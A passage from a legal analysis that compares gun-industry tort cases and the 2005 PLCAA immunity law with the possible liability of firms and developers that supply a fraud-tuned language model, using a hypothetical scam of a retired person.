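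The cases came out differently partly because they were at different procedural stages. The New York judges ruled on evidence from a four-week trial, while *Ileto* had only reached a motion to dismiss, and nobody had proved that Glock knew which distributors were at fault. The claim in *Ileto* also had some precedent. In 2002, Ohio's Supreme Court had allowed Cincinnati to sue gun makers over distribution, reasoning that the city was complaining about the makers' own conduct and not their failure to control somebody else.

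In 2004 the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Slain Postman's Mother Can Sue Weapon Makers*, several judges warned that the precedent could threaten manufacturers well beyond the gun industry. One dissenter thought the panel should have asked California's Supreme Court what the law was, as the Second Circuit had asked New York's highest court. The Ninth Circuit (2009) later dismissed the claims against Glock and RSR under the PLCAA, the 2005 immunity statute. The claim against China North survived because the company had no federal license and so wasn't protected by the statute, as Sorensen explains in a law review note.

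### Tracing data as notice

The victims in all these cases needed to show that makers knew where their guns were going, and relied heavily on traces. When the police recover a gun, they can ask the federal firearms bureau (ATF) to trace it. The bureau asks the maker which wholesaler bought it, asks the wholesaler which shop bought it, and then asks the shop for the first buyer's name.

A maker learns from each trace request that the authorities are interested in one of its guns, and Werdegar relied on this in her *Merrill* dissent. Navegar's staff answered the requests by phone or fax. From 1990 through 1993, its TEC-9 and TEC-22 pistols were traced 3,710 times, including 319 times in murder cases. Dennis Henigan (2001), one of the victims' lawyers, wrote in *Manufacturers of Firearms Must Be Held Accountable* that the TEC-9 was five times more likely than other handguns to turn up in a homicide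 trace.

Traces are much weaker evidence against a particular dealer. Stephen Halbrook (2004), a lawyer who defends gun rights, points out that a trace request does not imply that any seller did wrong, or even that anyone used the gun in a crime. The New York Court of Appeals noted that ATF did not tell makers why it was asking or what it found. The plaintiffs' own law enforcement experts agreed that makers should not investigate trafficking themselves, because doing so might disrupt a criminal case or endanger undercover officers.

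The most thorough use of tracing data was in *NAACP v. AcuSport* (2003), also before Weinstein. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People sued the main makers, importers and distributors of handguns for public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. It sought a court order changing their practices, not damages. The trial lasted about six weeks, and Weinstein let the plaintiffs obtain ATF data that nobody had analyzed before. FindLaw's *A Recent Ruling by Judge Weinstein Suggests That in the Future Lawsuits Against the Gun Industry May Succeed* called the data damning, in part because it pointed to a handful of retailers.

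Weinstein found that the industry's conduct had contributed to gun crime in New York. According to the Violence Policy Center's *Federal Judge Dismisses NAACP Lawsuit Against Gun Industry* (2003), a press release from a gun-control group, he held that the NAACP had proved a public nuisance by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. He still dismissed the suit because a private plaintiff in a public nuisance case must show a special kind of harm, different from everyone else's, and the NAACP had not. The makers therefore did not have to change anything.

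Later plaintiffs have had trouble using trace data this way. Weinstein restricted access to the data after the trial, and Congress passed a spending provision, the Tiahrt Amendment, that limits what ATF may disclose. Tang argues in *Taking Aim at Tiahrt* that dropping the amendment would let cities bring nuisance suits against the few "bad apple" gun sellers.

### A model seller and the direct link

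No court appears to have applied *Hamilton* to a language model, so how it would apply to the hypothetical firm is open to argument. The chain between the firm and the retired person who lost $80,000 is much shorter than the one in Fox's case, because the firm deals directly with the fraudster. If the firm keeps logs, a court order might let the retired person match the scam messages to one account. That evidence would identify the seller, which Fox could not do, and would show what the customer did with the product, which no gun trace can. The firm could also have closed the account, so it could realistically have prevented at least some of the harm.

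The firm would reply that *Hamilton* still favors it. Its potential victims are anyone with a phone and a bank account, a larger group than the victims of handgun crime. Closing an account also controls a tool and not a person, so the firm arguably lacks the "actual control" over the wrongdoer that New York requires. The retired person would do better to follow the reasoning in the Ohio case and base the claim on the firm's own conduct. Gathering scam scripts and training a model on them looks more like creating a danger than failing to police a customer. Courts would probably accept that argument more easily than the claim against Beretta. The economic loss rule would still be a separate obstacle.

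A careless seller may have logs of thousands of incriminating conversations that nobody on its staff has read, which makes it hard to decide whether the seller had notice of the fraud. The New York court excused gun makers from studying trace requests because ATF told them so little and because amateur investigations were dangerous. Neither reason applies to a firm that could search its own records, although customers' privacy might excuse it from searching. A seller can also avoid notice through logs by keeping none, or by supplying the model as a private installation, as WormGPT's seller offered to do. The victim would then have little more evidence than Fox had.

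Adverts would help the victim's case only if the fraudster had responded to them. People who bought WormGPT presumably went looking for it by name, so they are more like the doctor in the antibiotic case than like Ferri. A subscriber to a "helpful assistant for everyone" may have seen only the harmless advert. If the firm also promoted the model in a private fraud channel, the victim would want the channel's membership list or a record of the link the subscriber followed.

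The developer of the base model is in roughly Beretta's position, and perhaps further removed from the harm. Beretta could have changed or ended its contracts with distributors, but an open-weight developer has no such control over the people who download its model. Its main precaution would be not to publish, which would also cut off every lawful user. The New York court objected to the proposed limits on gun sales for a similar reason. A victim who could not tell which model the fraudster used would also struggle to rely on market-share liability, because the services that the Indiana University researchers tested differed far too much in quality to be interchangeable.

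The developer's position could change if it knew more about a particular customer. A developer that serves its model over the internet might receive a researcher's report naming the account behind a fraud service. If it kept supplying that account, its conduct would resemble what the victims alleged against Glock and come close to that of the maker with a corrupt distributor that the New York court described. An open-weight developer would receive the same report too late to cut off the firm, which would already have its copy of the model. To hold that developer liable, the retired person would probably need evidence of continuing help, such as paid technical support for a firm the developer knew was serving fraudsters. The nearest precedent in *Hamilton* would then be the case of the chemical maker and the illegal firecrackers.

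## Delana v. CED Sales: supplying a dangerous buyer

*Hamilton* left victims a possible negligent entrustment claim against a supplier who had reason to distrust a particular recipient. This claim works better against shops than against makers because shops deal directly with buyers. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc.* (2016), a Supreme Court of Missouri case, someone had warned the shop about the buyer by name.

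On June 25, 2012, Janet Delana called Odessa Gun & Pawn and begged its manager, Derrick Dady, not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the month before and had attempted suicide. She gave him her daughter's full name, birth date and Social Security number, and predicted that Weathers would try to buy another gun once her disability payment arrived.

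Two days later Dady sold Weathers a gun and ammunition. Within an hour she had shot and killed her father, Tex Delana. The state charged her with murder, but the court accepted her plea of not guilty by reason of mental disease or defect and committed her to the state's mental health department.

Even without the call, the evidence against Dady was strong. He recognized Weathers from her earlier purchase and remembered that she seemed "a little nervous and in a hurry". According to medical evaluations, he would have noticed her illness. Charles Doleshal, a principal of the company that ran the shop, testified that he trained staff never to refuse a customer who passed the background check, and Weathers had passed.

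Janet Delana sued for negligence and negligent entrustment, and the trial judge ruled for the shop on both claims without a trial. The Supreme Court of Missouri upheld the ruling on negligence, because the PLCAA bars ordinary negligence suits over the criminal misuse of guns. It unanimously revived the entrustment claim, which the PLCAA exempts. Lower Missouri courts had refused entrustment claims against sellers, reasoning in a 1997 car case that someone who gives up a car for good has not entrusted it to anybody. Judge Richard Teitelman answered that liability depends on what the supplier knew about the recipient, regardless of whether the supplier sold or lent the item. He cited older Missouri cases, including a 1920 decision against a defendant who had sold dangerous fireworks to two young children. The shop later settled for $2.2 million, so no jury decided whether it had been at fault.

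### Section 390 and the federal definition

Missouri, like many states, takes its definition of negligent entrustment from section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The PLCAA has its own definition, which courts use only to decide whether the Act bars a gun suit.

| Element | Section 390 | PLCAA |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anyone who supplies "directly or through a third person" | A seller |
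| Thing supplied | A chattel | A firearm, ammunition or a component of either |
| Supplier's knowledge | "Knows or has reason to know" | "Knows, or reasonably should know" |
| Recipient | Likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience "or otherwise" | Likely to use it dangerously, and does |
| Danger | Unreasonable risk of physical harm to the user and to others whom the supplier should expect its use to endanger | Unreasonable risk of physical injury to the user or others |
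| Result | Physical harm | State law decides, since the statute creates no right to sue |

A gun plaintiff therefore has to meet the requirements in both columns. The PLCAA's entrustment exception covers only sellers, which also protects some manufacturers. Everytown Law reports that an Illinois trial judge dismissed an entrustment claim against Smith & Wesson in 2025 because the complaint did not show that the company had sold the gun as a wholesaler or retailer.

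Comment a to section 390 extends the rule to sellers, lessors, donors and lenders, so giving a fraud-tuned model away for free does not exempt the supplier. Comment b covers a recipient who could use the thing safely but has "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it". Most entrustment cases concern people who were too young, drunk or ill to use the thing safely. A fraudster is usually competent, so the hypothetical retired person who lost $80,000 would have to rely on comment b and argue that the subscriber's purpose made the supply dangerous.

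### What the seller has to know

The warning in *Delana* was unusually explicit. More often, a plaintiff has to reconstruct what a sales clerk saw. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation*, decided by the Florida Supreme Court in 1997, Thomas Knapp, who by his own account had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer that day, bought a rifle and bullets at a K-Mart. He followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, from a bar, rammed the car she was in off the road and shot her, leaving her quadriplegic.

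The clerk testified that Knapp did not seem drunk. But Knapp's handwriting on the federal purchase form was illegible, so the clerk filled out a second form himself and had Knapp initial the answers. A jury found K-Mart negligent, but an appeals court reversed, holding that Florida's gun statutes precluded the claim. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed and held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to someone it knows is drunk.

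Kitchen still did not get her verdict back. The appeals court had also ordered a new trial because the trial judge told jurors that breaking K-Mart's own policy against selling guns to drunk people was evidence of negligence, and the state's highest court left that order in place. A victim who relied on a model seller's published ban on fraud might meet the same objection.

Sellers who never meet their customers have fared better. The Florida Supreme Court distinguished a Michigan case in which an attacker had picked his ammunition from a self-service shelf without an employee's help. In *Phillips v. Lucky Gunner* (2015), a federal judge in Colorado rejected the theory that selling hazardous items online, with no human contact, is negligent entrustment in itself. A buyer who pays for a model on a web page in cryptocurrency and gets a password has even less contact with the seller than a shopper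 at a self-service shelf. A careless seller of a model may therefore know too little at the time of sale to be liable, and *Phillips* suggests that a court would not treat the lack of contact itself as negligent entrustment.

A seller can also be liable when the obviously dangerous person is the buyer's companion. In 2009 Jacob Collins bought a pistol at Badger Guns, near Milwaukee, for 18-year-old Julius Burton, who had come to the shop with him. Burton was too young to buy a handgun from a dealer. He later shot two police officers. In October 2015 a jury found the shop liable for negligent entrustment, among other claims, and awarded the officers $5.7 million. Everytown Law calls the case the first against a gun store to reach trial after the PLCAA became law.

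Many straw-purchase suits are decided on similar evidence. In *Chiapperini v Gander Mtn. Co., Inc*, the plaintiffs alleged that a New York shop should have recognized a straw purchase from the role that the real buyer, William Spengler, played in it. In 2014 a trial judge allowed the entrustment claim to continue. The equivalent for the model seller would be an account that one person opens and a scam office uses. The seller might be able to identify the real customer from dozens of simultaneous sessions, or from a support request by someone other than the subscriber.

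Knowing that a product is dangerous has not been enough to make its seller liable. In *Timperio v. Bronx-Lebanon Hospital Center* (Gardephe, 2019), Justin Timperio, a medical resident shot by a gunman in a Bronx hospital, sued the shop that sold the AR-15 rifle. He argued that selling an AR-15 to anyone was negligent because so many mass shooters had used them, but he did not allege that the shop had known anything about the gunman. Judge Gardephe dismissed the claim. A Kentucky judge reached a different result in 2025 because the plaintiffs described the customer himself. According to Everytown Law, they alleged that he had behaved so strangely in the shop that another patron considered calling the police.

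*Timperio* is the main obstacle for a victim who can show only that the firm trained its model on scam scripts, because that is evidence about the product, not the buyer. The victim would answer that AR-15s and fraud-tuned models have different kinds of buyers. Most people who own an AR-15 never shoot anyone, so a seller learns little about a buyer from the sale. But if nearly everyone who subscribes to a fraud-tuned model is a fraudster, a seller who knows what the model does also knows a good deal about its customers. The argument weakens as the share of honest customers grows, and it would probably fail against the seller of a general assistant that merely refuses fewer requests than its competitors.

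### Suppliers further up the chain

The families who sued after the Sandy Hook school shooting tried to extend negligent entrustment to the gun's maker. Bushmaster sold the rifle to a distributor, which sold it to a shop, which sold it to Nancy Lanza in March 2010. Her son Adam used it in December 2012 to kill 26 people at the school. The families argued that the companies could foresee the rifle reaching somebody like him, partly because buyers often share such guns with young men in their families. They did not allege that Nancy Lanza was dangerous or that the shop's staff had been careless.

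A group of law professors supported the plaintiffs in the *Soto Amicus Brief* (2017). The professors argued that entrustment can pass through several hands, and that a supplier can be liable without knowing who the final user will be or having specific knowledge that the first recipient is unfit.

Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the theory in 2019, in an opinion reprinted in the *Remington Appendix to Cert Petition* (2019). The court traced the tort to *Dixon v. Bell*, an 1816 English case in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and someone was accidentally shot. From later cases it drew the rule that the supplier must have reason to think the direct recipient is likely to use the thing dangerously. The families had cited cases in which someone other than the direct recipient caused the harm, but the court noted that in each one the supplier had a specific reason to distrust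 the direct recipient, who in one case was an employee known for playing with explosives.

The court left open two questions that matter for models. First, it did not decide whether a supplier is liable when it has reason to believe that a harmless buyer will pass the product to a particular dangerous person. Courts elsewhere have allowed such claims, for example when a parent bought a gun for a child who was in the shop. Second, it accepted that some classes of people, such as young children or blind people given a car, are so plainly unfit that a supplier can be liable without knowing about the individual. It refused to apply this to gun buyers because the families did not claim that such buyers usually, or even frequently, misused their rifles.

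The retired person could use the same reasoning, because a firm that sells only through a channel for fraudsters is supplying a group whose members usually misuse the product. But the class cases concern people who cannot use a thing safely, and a court might decline to extend them to people who choose to do harm.

*Soto* is a serious obstacle to a claim against the developer of the base model. The firm received the model directly from the developer, so the retired person would have to show that the developer had reason to distrust the firm. As under *Hamilton*, this is more realistic against a developer that serves the model over the internet than against one that has published its weights. The court in *Soto* did allow a separate claim about the rifle's advertising to continue, which the next section discusses.

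### Lenders, sellers and subscriptions

In some states, none of this evidence would help a case against a seller, because only someone who lends a thing can entrust it. The leading case is *In re Academy*, which survivors and relatives brought after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017. Academy, a sporting goods chain, had sold him the rifle. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit.

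In *In re Academy, Ltd*, Justice Jeffrey Boyd agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. The majority thought the PLCAA barred the entrustment claim because Texas law did not recognize it. Boyd thought the claim met the PLCAA's own definition of negligent entrustment and so survived the federal bar, but failed under Texas law. He traced the Texas rule to a 1956 decision about a vehicle sale. The rule's rationale is that owners have the right to control how others use their property, and sellers give up that right. Mississippi's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2007 in a suit against a Yamaha dealer. Everytown Law counts these states as a minority of those that have considered the question.

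If control is the reason for the rule, a seller who keeps control should not benefit from it. A firm that runs a model on its own servers keeps the weights, sets the standing instructions and can end a customer's access within minutes. Its subscribers pay for use and own nothing, so the arrangement is closer to renting a car than to buying one. The terms of each deal would matter. WormGPT's first seller, for instance, offered both monthly access and a private installation.

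| How the user gets the model | What the supplier still controls | Nearest ordinary transaction | Prospects in a lender-only state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted subscription | The weights, the servers and the account | Rental | Arguable |
| Private installation or source code | Little or nothing | Sale | Poor |
| Open-weight download | Almost nothing | Gift | Poor |

The firm would reply that a loan requires handing something over. Subscribers never possess the model and only send it messages and read the answers, so the firm might call its business a service to which entrustment does not apply. The best counterargument is probably section 308 of the Restatement, which does not mention handing anything over. No court appears to have ruled on the point for software.

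Hosting also affects when a seller's knowledge can make it liable, even in states like Missouri that accept claims against sellers. If Janet Delana had called Odessa Gun & Pawn an hour after the sale, her warning could not have made the sale negligent. But a firm that hosts a model supplies it again each time the subscriber logs in, so a complaint from a victim, a bank or the police could create liability for every fraud that follows. Such a complaint would matter most against a careless seller, which has no other source of knowledge about its customers. The retired person would still need to show that the firm received the warning early enough to act on it before the $80,000 left the account.

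### Is a model a chattel?

The drafters of section 390 had things like cars and guns in mind when they wrote "chattel", and it is unsettled whether the word covers a model. Courts have stretched similar terms in other areas of law. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as "goods" under the law of sales. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court let a man sue over the taking of his electronic records for conversion, which had traditionally protected only tangible property. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

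None of those cases concerned entrustment, and other authority favors the seller. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a mushroom guide's contents as a product after readers who relied on it became gravely ill. A seller could likewise describe a language model's scam script as words that someone else chose to use. The victim would reply that the publisher in *Winter* did not intend the guide to harm anyone, whereas the seller's model was tuned for fraud.

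Whether a model is downloaded or hosted, part of the entrustment claim is harder to argue. A downloaded file is more like an object, because the user can keep it or pass it on, but the supplier has given up control. The supplier of a hosted model keeps control, but the user receives nothing that resembles an object. Victims are better off relying on broader wording where they can find it, such as "thing" in section 308 or "potentially dangerous instrumentality" in *Soto*'s description of the tort. A plaintiff has since pleaded entrustment against OpenAI, in a case discussed below.

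### The requirement of physical harm

Even if a model is a chattel, section 390 applies only where the supplier could expect physical harm and physical harm followed. The Restatement defines physical harm as damage to the human body, land or chattels, which does not cover losing $80,000 by bank transfer. The retired person's section 390 claim therefore fails against all three defendants, including a knowing seller who watched the fraud happen.

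Some fraud ends in physical harm. Blackmailers who threaten to publish intimate pictures have driven teenagers to suicide, and victims of romance scams have killed themselves after losing their savings. A family could argue that section 390 applies to such a death. They would need evidence that the supplier had reason to expect bodily harm, such as a support request about a target who was threatening suicide. The defendant would answer that the suicide was a new cause for which it was not responsible. Even so, the family's claim would be much closer to the existing cases than the retired person's claim.

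The retired person could plead ordinary negligence instead of section 390 and still argue, as in entrustment, that a supplier with good reason to distrust a customer must refuse to serve him. The law professors in *Soto* described entrustment as a specific application of negligence principles, and the Supreme Court of Missouri treated its old fireworks case as one of entrustment, although the original opinion spoke only of negligence. The PLCAA barred Janet Delana from suing for ordinary negligence, but it does not cover software.

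Courts have rarely extended the idea to money, though disputes about credit cards come close. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a man sued three banks that had issued cards to an impostor who used his name. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that card issuers owed no duty to strangers whose identities thieves might steal. But in *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal judge in Tennessee reasoned that a bank had a duty to check that an application was genuine before it issued a card. Both cases concerned a company that carelessly gave a fraudster the tool for a fraud, as a careless model seller does. However, the banks had the victims' names on the applications, while a model seller usually doesn't know whom its customers will target.

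### Loss of money alone

An ordinary negligence claim would then face the economic loss rule, which has two forms. The first prevents the buyer of a defective product from suing in negligence when the product damages only itself, because the buyer could have bargained for a warranty. This form does not apply to the retired person, who bought nothing from the firm. The second prevents strangers from suing over carelessness that costs them only money. The classic example is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the ship's charterer for the time it could not use the ship.

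Judges defend this second form mainly by arguing that liability would otherwise be too broad. One careless act can cause financial losses to thousands of people, and those losses can cause others, while physical injuries and property damage tend to be more limited. A model that serves thousands of fraudsters is a good example of what worries them. The counterargument is that the seller's potential liability is large because it has supplied the means for a great deal of fraud, and that it could reduce that liability by checking its customers.

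Some states make an exception when the defendant could foresee harm to a particular, identifiable group. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), after a chemical leak from a railway car forced an airline to leave its terminal. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), the Fifth Circuit applied New Jersey law to losses caused by a crime. Hackers had stolen card data from a payment company, and the banks that issued the cards had to replace them and refund customers. The court let the banks' negligence claim continue because the company knew which banks its carelessness would hurt and they might have no other remedy.

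The Seventh Circuit ruled the other way in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a similar case under Illinois and Missouri law. It relied partly on the contracts that divide such losses among the banks and shops in the card networks. The retired person has no such contract and could never have negotiated one with a fraudster's software supplier, which is a fair reason to treat the two cases differently. It is harder to show that the victims form an identifiable group. If the scripts imitate one bank's fraud department, the likely victims are that bank's customers, but a general romance scam could be aimed at almost anyone.

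The rule limits negligence claims and generally does not protect people who take part in a fraud. A victim who can prove that the seller knew of the fraud would therefore do better to sue for aiding and abetting than for negligent entrustment. Consumer protection statutes can also allow claims for lost money, and the advertising claim that survived in *Soto* rested on one. A careless seller benefits more from the rule, because the evidence against it seldom shows more than negligence. The developer of an open-weight model would probably benefit most. It cannot identify the victims or the subscribers, and without the rule it might be liable for losses from every fraud tool that strangers built on its model.

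## The 2005 gun immunity law and Soto v. Bushmaster

The Sandy Hook families had to show that the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which Congress passed in October 2005, allowed their suit before they could contest Bushmaster's advertising. They did so with a claim under a state consumer protection statute. Someone who lost money to a fraud-tuned model could try a similar claim, and the PLCAA would not apply.

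### Whom the Act protects

The 2005 law bars anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court. The term covers any civil suit or administrative proceeding against a gun maker, a gun seller or a trade association over harm resulting from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, ammunition or a component of either. The bar applies whether the plaintiff is a shooting victim or a city, and whether the plaintiff seeks compensation, a fine or an order changing how the company does business. Congress also required courts to dismiss suits already under way, which ended the claim against Glock in *Ileto*.

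The law protects makers, importers and dealers only if they hold the federal license for their trade. Its clause on ammunition sellers contains no license requirement.

Six kinds of suit fall outside the ban.

| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Convicted supplier | A victim may sue someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime |
| Negligent entrustment and negligence per se | A victim may sue a seller that supplied a person it should have known was dangerous, or whose carelessness consisted of breaking a safety law |
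| Predicate exception | A victim may sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm |
| Contract and warranty | A buyer may sue over a broken contract or warranty |
| Defective product | An injured person may sue over a defect in design or manufacture, unless a deliberate crime caused the gun to fire |
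| Government enforcement | The U.S. Attorney General may enforce the main federal gun laws |

These exceptions lift the federal bar but don't create a right to sue, so a plaintiff still needs a claim under another law, usually a state law.

Under the exception for defective products, if a deliberate crime caused the gun to fire, that crime counts as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, so the seller is not liable. Ordinary tort law often lets a jury hold a careless supplier responsible alongside the criminal. If a legislature copied the sole-cause clause for software, a fraudster's deceit would defeat every defect claim against a model's seller, however poor the model's safeguards.

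The predicate exception's two examples are companies that falsify or omit sales records and companies that help sell a gun to someone they have reason to believe is legally barred from owning one. Both include aiding and abetting, which the Supreme Court considered in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, discussed below. Justice Kagan wrote in that case that a violation "opens a path" to holding a gun maker liable for what somebody else did with its weapon, as quoted in Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*. Neither example mentions advertising, an omission that became important in *Soto*.

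### What Congress wanted, and what critics answer

Congress was reacting to a wave of lawsuits, many of them by cities. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 makers, 12 shops and four distributors, arguing that they had created a public nuisance that cost its police and public hospital money. New Orleans argued that makers should have adopted technology that lets only a gun's owner fire it. Plaintiffs representing 30 states eventually brought such suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).

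The Act opens with Congress's reasons, which Everytown Law's *Annotated Text of PLCAA* reprints. Congress called it an abuse of the legal system to make an industry pay for harm "solely caused by others". It warned that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had considered, and that other industries could be treated the same way. It also wanted to preserve citizens' access to guns for lawful purposes. Supporters argued in debate that legal costs could raise gun prices and that a single successful suit might destroy the industry.

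Senator Dianne Feinstein answered that tort law generally holds people liable for their negligence "even if others are liable as well", and that the bill gave gun companies an immunity no other industry had. Senator Jack Reed pointed out that only 57 of about 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry. Reed's figure is weak evidence about cost, because one city's suit could seek more money than thousands of car accident cases. The industry's claims about its legal costs were also hard to check, since most gun companies were privately owned and did not have to publish their legal expenses.

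Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment that would have narrowed the immunity by allowing suits where a company's recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of death or injury. Earlier versions of the bill included it, but the final Act did not. Members have introduced bills to repeal all or part of the Act in every Congress since 2013. Dale (2023) argues in the *Minnesota Law Review* that the Act has distorted litigation in favor of gun makers and that courts had largely closed the predicate exception to victims before *Soto*. A 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. Supporters could cite that result as evidence that the suits threatened lawful commerce, while critics could argue that the immunity put more handguns into circulation.

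### Immunity on top of regulation

Congress justified the immunity partly by noting that other laws already regulated guns heavily. A dealer must hold a federal license, run background checks on ordinary buyers and record who they are. A dealer who knowingly falsifies those records commits a crime and can lose immunity through the predicate exception. In *Williams v. Beemiller*, the New York straw-purchase case, the plaintiffs overcame PLCAA immunity by alleging such violations.

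The rules do not stop every dangerous sale. Colby Weathers passed her background check, so her mother had to rely on the entrustment exception to sue the Missouri shop that had ignored the mother's warning. Still, the immunity protects businesses whose licenses the government can revoke and whose records investigators can inspect.

Model sellers have no duties comparable to the gun trade's checks, so anyone who cites the PLCAA as a precedent for the AI immunity bills discussed below would need to explain what would replace those checks.

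### The adverts in *Soto*

In December 2014, nine families sued the companies that had made, distributed and sold the rifle used at Sandy Hook. The Connecticut Supreme Court had to assume at that stage that the families' allegations were true, so its opinion in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019) describes the companies' adverts as the families alleged them. One advert showed soldiers on patrol in a jungle with Bushmaster rifles. Another promoted the company's civilian rifles as "the ultimate combat weapons system". A third showed a close-up of an AR-15 with the slogan "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." Catalogs listed a 30-round magazine as standard equipment. The families said that companies promote hunting and target rifles differently, and that these adverts encouraged civilians to attack people they saw as enemies.

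The families sued under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Connecticut courts ask, among other things, whether a practice is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. Federal law has a similar ban, but only the government can enforce it. Connecticut also lets private people sue, according to *Connecticut Supreme Court Ruling in Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International* (2019), a note on the case by the law firm Wiggin and Dana.

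The families also argued that selling such a rifle to any civilian was an unfair practice in itself. This claim came too late because CUTPA has a three-year time limit and the shop had sold the rifle to Nancy Lanza in March 2010. The advertising claim could proceed because the complaint described the adverts mostly in the present tense, which let the judges infer that the campaign had continued.

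### Suing over an advert aimed at someone else

The trial judge had dismissed the CUTPA claims because the families had never done business with the companies, but the state's highest court disagreed. As first passed in 1973, CUTPA limited private suits to people who had bought or leased something. Amendments in 1975 and 1979 removed that limit, and now "any person who suffers any ascertainable loss of money or property" because of a banned practice can sue.

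The plaintiff's loss must still follow closely enough from the practice. In 2001 the same court had rejected a suit by the city of Bridgeport over the costs of gun violence, because the city's losses depended on injuries to other people. Judges would have struggled to calculate those losses and to avoid making the companies pay twice, and the people who had been shot were better placed to sue. The Sandy Hook victims had themselves been shot, and the court reasoned that if they could not challenge the adverts, no one could.

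Justice Richard Palmer's majority opinion distinguished misleading adverts from adverts that encourage crime or dangerous behavior. A misleading advert mainly hurts customers who believe it and buy the wrong thing, while the second kind is at least as likely to hurt people who bought nothing. His example of the second kind was a racy sports car commercial, which might lead viewers to drive their own cars dangerously and injure passengers or pedestrians.

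The companies also argued that CUTPA compensates only financial losses. The court rejected this too, partly because regulators had long used the equivalent federal law against adverts likely to cause physical injury. In the 1970s, for example, they acted against adverts that showed children cooking without close adult supervision or using hairdryers beside a filled sink.

### Through the predicate exception

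The families still had to show that CUTPA, which regulates businesses of every kind, was "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Other courts had disagreed about what "applicable" means. An Indiana appeals court ruled in 2007 that the word covers any law capable of being applied to gun sales, and let the city of Gary rely on a nuisance statute. The Second Circuit rejected that reading in 2008, but accepted general laws that courts had already applied to gun sales or that clearly implicated such sales. The Ninth Circuit refused in *Ileto* to count California's nuisance law, but did not decide whether other statutes could count.

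Palmer concluded that CUTPA qualified. In 2005 no federal statute and only a handful of state statutes specifically covered gun advertising, so he reasoned that Congress would hardly have mentioned "marketing" unless it had general consumer protection laws in mind. Connecticut courts had already applied CUTPA to gun sales, which helped satisfy the Second Circuit's test. Palmer also pointed to a failed 2005 bill that would have protected fast-food companies from obesity suits. Its exception used nearly the same wording, and its legislative history showed that the exception covered consumer protection laws.

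The companies replied that this reading would allow almost any gun suit. Palmer answered that the claim concerned one family of companies and its "uniquely unscrupulous" adverts for one weapon. He also relied on the phrase "solely caused by others", reasoning that a company that promotes criminal use of its product shares the blame for the result.

Three of the seven justices dissented (Connecticut Supreme Court, 2019). Justice Robinson argued that the exception covers only statutes specifically about the sale and marketing of guns and ammunition. He would have struck the whole complaint, writing that "the distastefulness of a federal law does not diminish its preemptive effect". The question is close, and the majority accepted that the companies' interpretation was "not implausible". The two examples in the exception support Robinson's reading, since both involve duties specific to gun sales,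 but Palmer thought Congress had added them only to answer a political attack over a widely reported sniper case.

The dissenting justices disagreed with the majority only about the PLCAA. The court was unanimous on the questions of Connecticut law, including who may sue over an advert. Those state-law rulings are more useful to victims of a fraud-tuned model than the PLCAA ruling, because no software seller has PLCAA immunity.

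The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 2019, and courts still disagree about the exception. In a suit over the 2022 shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, the plaintiffs allege that a retailer sold the gunman an assault weapon knowing that he lived in a town that banned it. Everytown Law's *Plaintiffs' Answer to Bud's Gun Shop's Petition for Leave to Appeal* (2025) reports that the trial judge refused to dismiss the claim but asked a higher court about the town's ordinance. Everytown Law (2026) cited *Soto* again in a June brief against Smith & Wesson, arguing that one predicate violation allows all of a plaintiff's common-law claims to proceed.

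### Why the adverts mattered when the sale did not

The entrustment claim failed because nobody had alleged that the shop had reason to distrust Nancy Lanza. The advertising claim did not depend on who bought the rifle, because the adverts could have reached her son directly. The alleged wrong was the companies' own message to the public, so the families did not need to show that the companies knew anything about him.

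In exchange, the families had to prove more to establish causation. They alleged that Adam Lanza was unusually receptive to military advertising because he had dreamed as a child of joining the Army Rangers. For the attack, he could have chosen from three handguns, a shotgun, two bolt-action rifles and three samurai swords, but he took the Bushmaster, partly, they said, because its marketing linked it to the military. On this account, it would be enough that the adverts made the attack deadlier, even if they did not cause it.

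Palmer warned that proving this "may prove to be a Herculean task". The families would have needed evidence that Lanza had seen the adverts and that they had influenced him. The complaint itself gave another reason for his choice of rifle, its efficiency at killing many people. It also described his devotion to shooting games that featured similar weapons, but those games were not adverts. In *Merrill* a comparable claim had failed for lack of such evidence, but the Connecticut judges distinguished that case because theirs had not yet reached the stage of producing evidence.

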